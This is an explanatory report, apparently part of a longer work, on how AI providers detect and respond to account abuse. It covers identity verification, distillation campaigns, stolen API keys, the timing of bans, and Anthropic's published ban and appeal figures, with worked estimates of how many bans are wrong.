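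Customers seem more likely to complete identity checks when they are used to them. *The conversion paradox*, by the payment company Stripe, reports that French card issuers require these checks twice as often as issuers in other markets, yet their customers usually complete them. Stripe attributes this partly to France's early adoption of cards with a PIN.

The losses are easy to overlook because payment companies usually record an abandoned identity check as an abandoned purchase, according to Forter's *EMEA Research Report* (2026). Forter sells fraud-prevention software, but AI providers face this problem too, because a customer who gives up on an identity check looks exactly like a campaign operator who does.

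### Identity checks on AI accounts

When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals provide a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

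An identity check could settle the case of the lawful firm with forty keys, which is hard to distinguish from a coordinated campaign by payment, timing or prompts. The firm can show that it is a registered company and explain why its accounts belong together. A security researcher can't prove good intentions with a passport, but the provider at least knows who is responsible for the account.

Honest people can fail an identity check for ordinary reasons. Anthropic lists blurry photos, expired documents and mistyped registration numbers as causes, and it does not accept digital IDs or student cards. Users get several attempts and can then ask for help.

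The hypothetical provider's prompt test flagged 4,500 campaign accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Suppose the provider asks them all for identification, and 80% of the campaign accounts and 19% of the innocent ones fail or give up. Banning those accounts would remove 3,600 campaign accounts and 1,900 innocent ones. That is much better than banning all 10,000 innocent customers, but about a third of the bans would still be wrong. The 19% comes from card payments. The rate could be higher for identity checks, because they require more than a payment code, or lower, because people may try harder to keep an account they use every day than to complete one purchase.

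Passing an identity check doesn't prove that a user is honest. Anthropic describes a criminal group that tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other services and then used their verified sessions. Providers should therefore keep monitoring accounts that pass, especially if their use changes soon afterwards.

Identity documents could also help link accounts, but Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. It is unclear whether investigators could compare documents across accounts without breaking Anthropic's promise.

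### Whether to ban at once

Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation before it acts, but it also says that when it is confident a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

Waiting makes sense when an early ban would remove only a few accounts and alert the operator. Suppose investigators have identified a fifth of a campaign's accounts. If they ban those and the operator replaces them in three days, the ban prevents 0.6 days' worth of the campaign's output. If they instead spend ten days mapping the group and then ban 90% of it, and the operator takes 30 days to rebuild, the ban prevents about 27 days' worth.

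This comparison assumes that the early ban would ruin the investigation. If investigators could still track the remaining accounts after the ban, they would gain nothing by waiting. Alibaba's quick move to a second pool of accounts suggests that investigators may also overestimate how long the operator will need to rebuild. At Alibaba's average rate, a two-week investigation would have let through about 23 million more exchanges.

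During an attack on a hospital, waiting even one more day to act may be too long. The provider can immediately refuse the dangerous requests and warn the hospital, while leaving the accounts open long enough to trace them. If it cannot reliably block the harmful requests, it should ban the accounts it knows about and accept that some of the others may escape. Setting a deadline at the start of the investigation would also help, because investigators can nearly always find another account.

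### When the account holder is a victim

An account may send harmful requests because someone has stolen its API key. A group of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, which Anthropic calls GTG-50014, stole AI keys while breaking into companies. The group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic does not say when it first noticed the misuse.

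A thief can sell a stolen key or use it for computing at the owner's expense, and the activity looks like the owner's. In another case, a hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'.

Even accounts in a reseller's pool may belong to victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins. It then sold the logins to other resellers. Banning those customers as campaign operators would be a mistake.

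An account's history can help reveal a stolen key, though it is little use against accounts opened for a campaign. If a company has used Claude to summarise invoices for a year and someone suddenly uses its key to probe other companies' networks, theft is a likely explanation. The provider can also ask the account's owner whether the work is theirs, as a bank would ask a customer about a payment. The owner usually wants the misuse to stop.

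In most such cases, the provider should cancel the key and leave the account open. The owner's product may stop working until staff install a new key, so a short warning beforehand is reasonable if the thief is only running up a bill. During an active attack, the provider should cancel the key first and explain afterwards. It should contact the owner through a channel the intruder is unlikely to control, since someone who stole a key from a company's systems may be reading its email too. The owner also has to find out how the key leaked, or the thief may steal the new key too.

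### Ban and appeal figures

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. For July to December 2025, it reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans (Anthropic, 2026). Its next update has far higher figures for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes the two earlier periods (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2025), and its last two columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

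| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

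Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. It may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at correcting them.

None of these columns gives the false-positive rate. To calculate it, Anthropic would need to know how many innocent accounts it banned and how many innocent accounts it had in total. The number of overturned bans is a poor estimate of how many innocent accounts were banned, because many people never appeal. Users must log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form (*Safeguards warnings and appeals*), which may stop anyone who has lost control of their account. Reviewers can also mistakenly uphold an innocent user's ban or overturn a guilty user's.

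Suppose all 42,000 overturned bans in early 2026 were mistakes. If half of the wrongly banned customers appealed successfully, 84,000 bans were wrong, or 0.7% of all bans. If only one in 20 did, 840,000 were wrong, or 7.4%. Assuming 100 million innocent accounts, the false-positive rate would be about 0.08% in the first case and 0.8% in the second.

The totals also combine bans for breaching the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so they can't be used to judge a campaign detector. The descriptions from 2025 mention only the usage policy, so some of the later growth could come from counting more kinds of ban.

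A random sample of bans would be more informative than appeals. If Anthropic's reviewers re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen banned accounts and found 30 mistakes, that would suggest about 3% of its bans were wrong (between 2% and 4%, allowing for chance). At that rate, roughly 340,000 accounts would have been wrongly banned in early 2026. API customers would need a separate sample, because a few hundred wrongly banned businesses would barely show up in a sample dominated by throwaway accounts.
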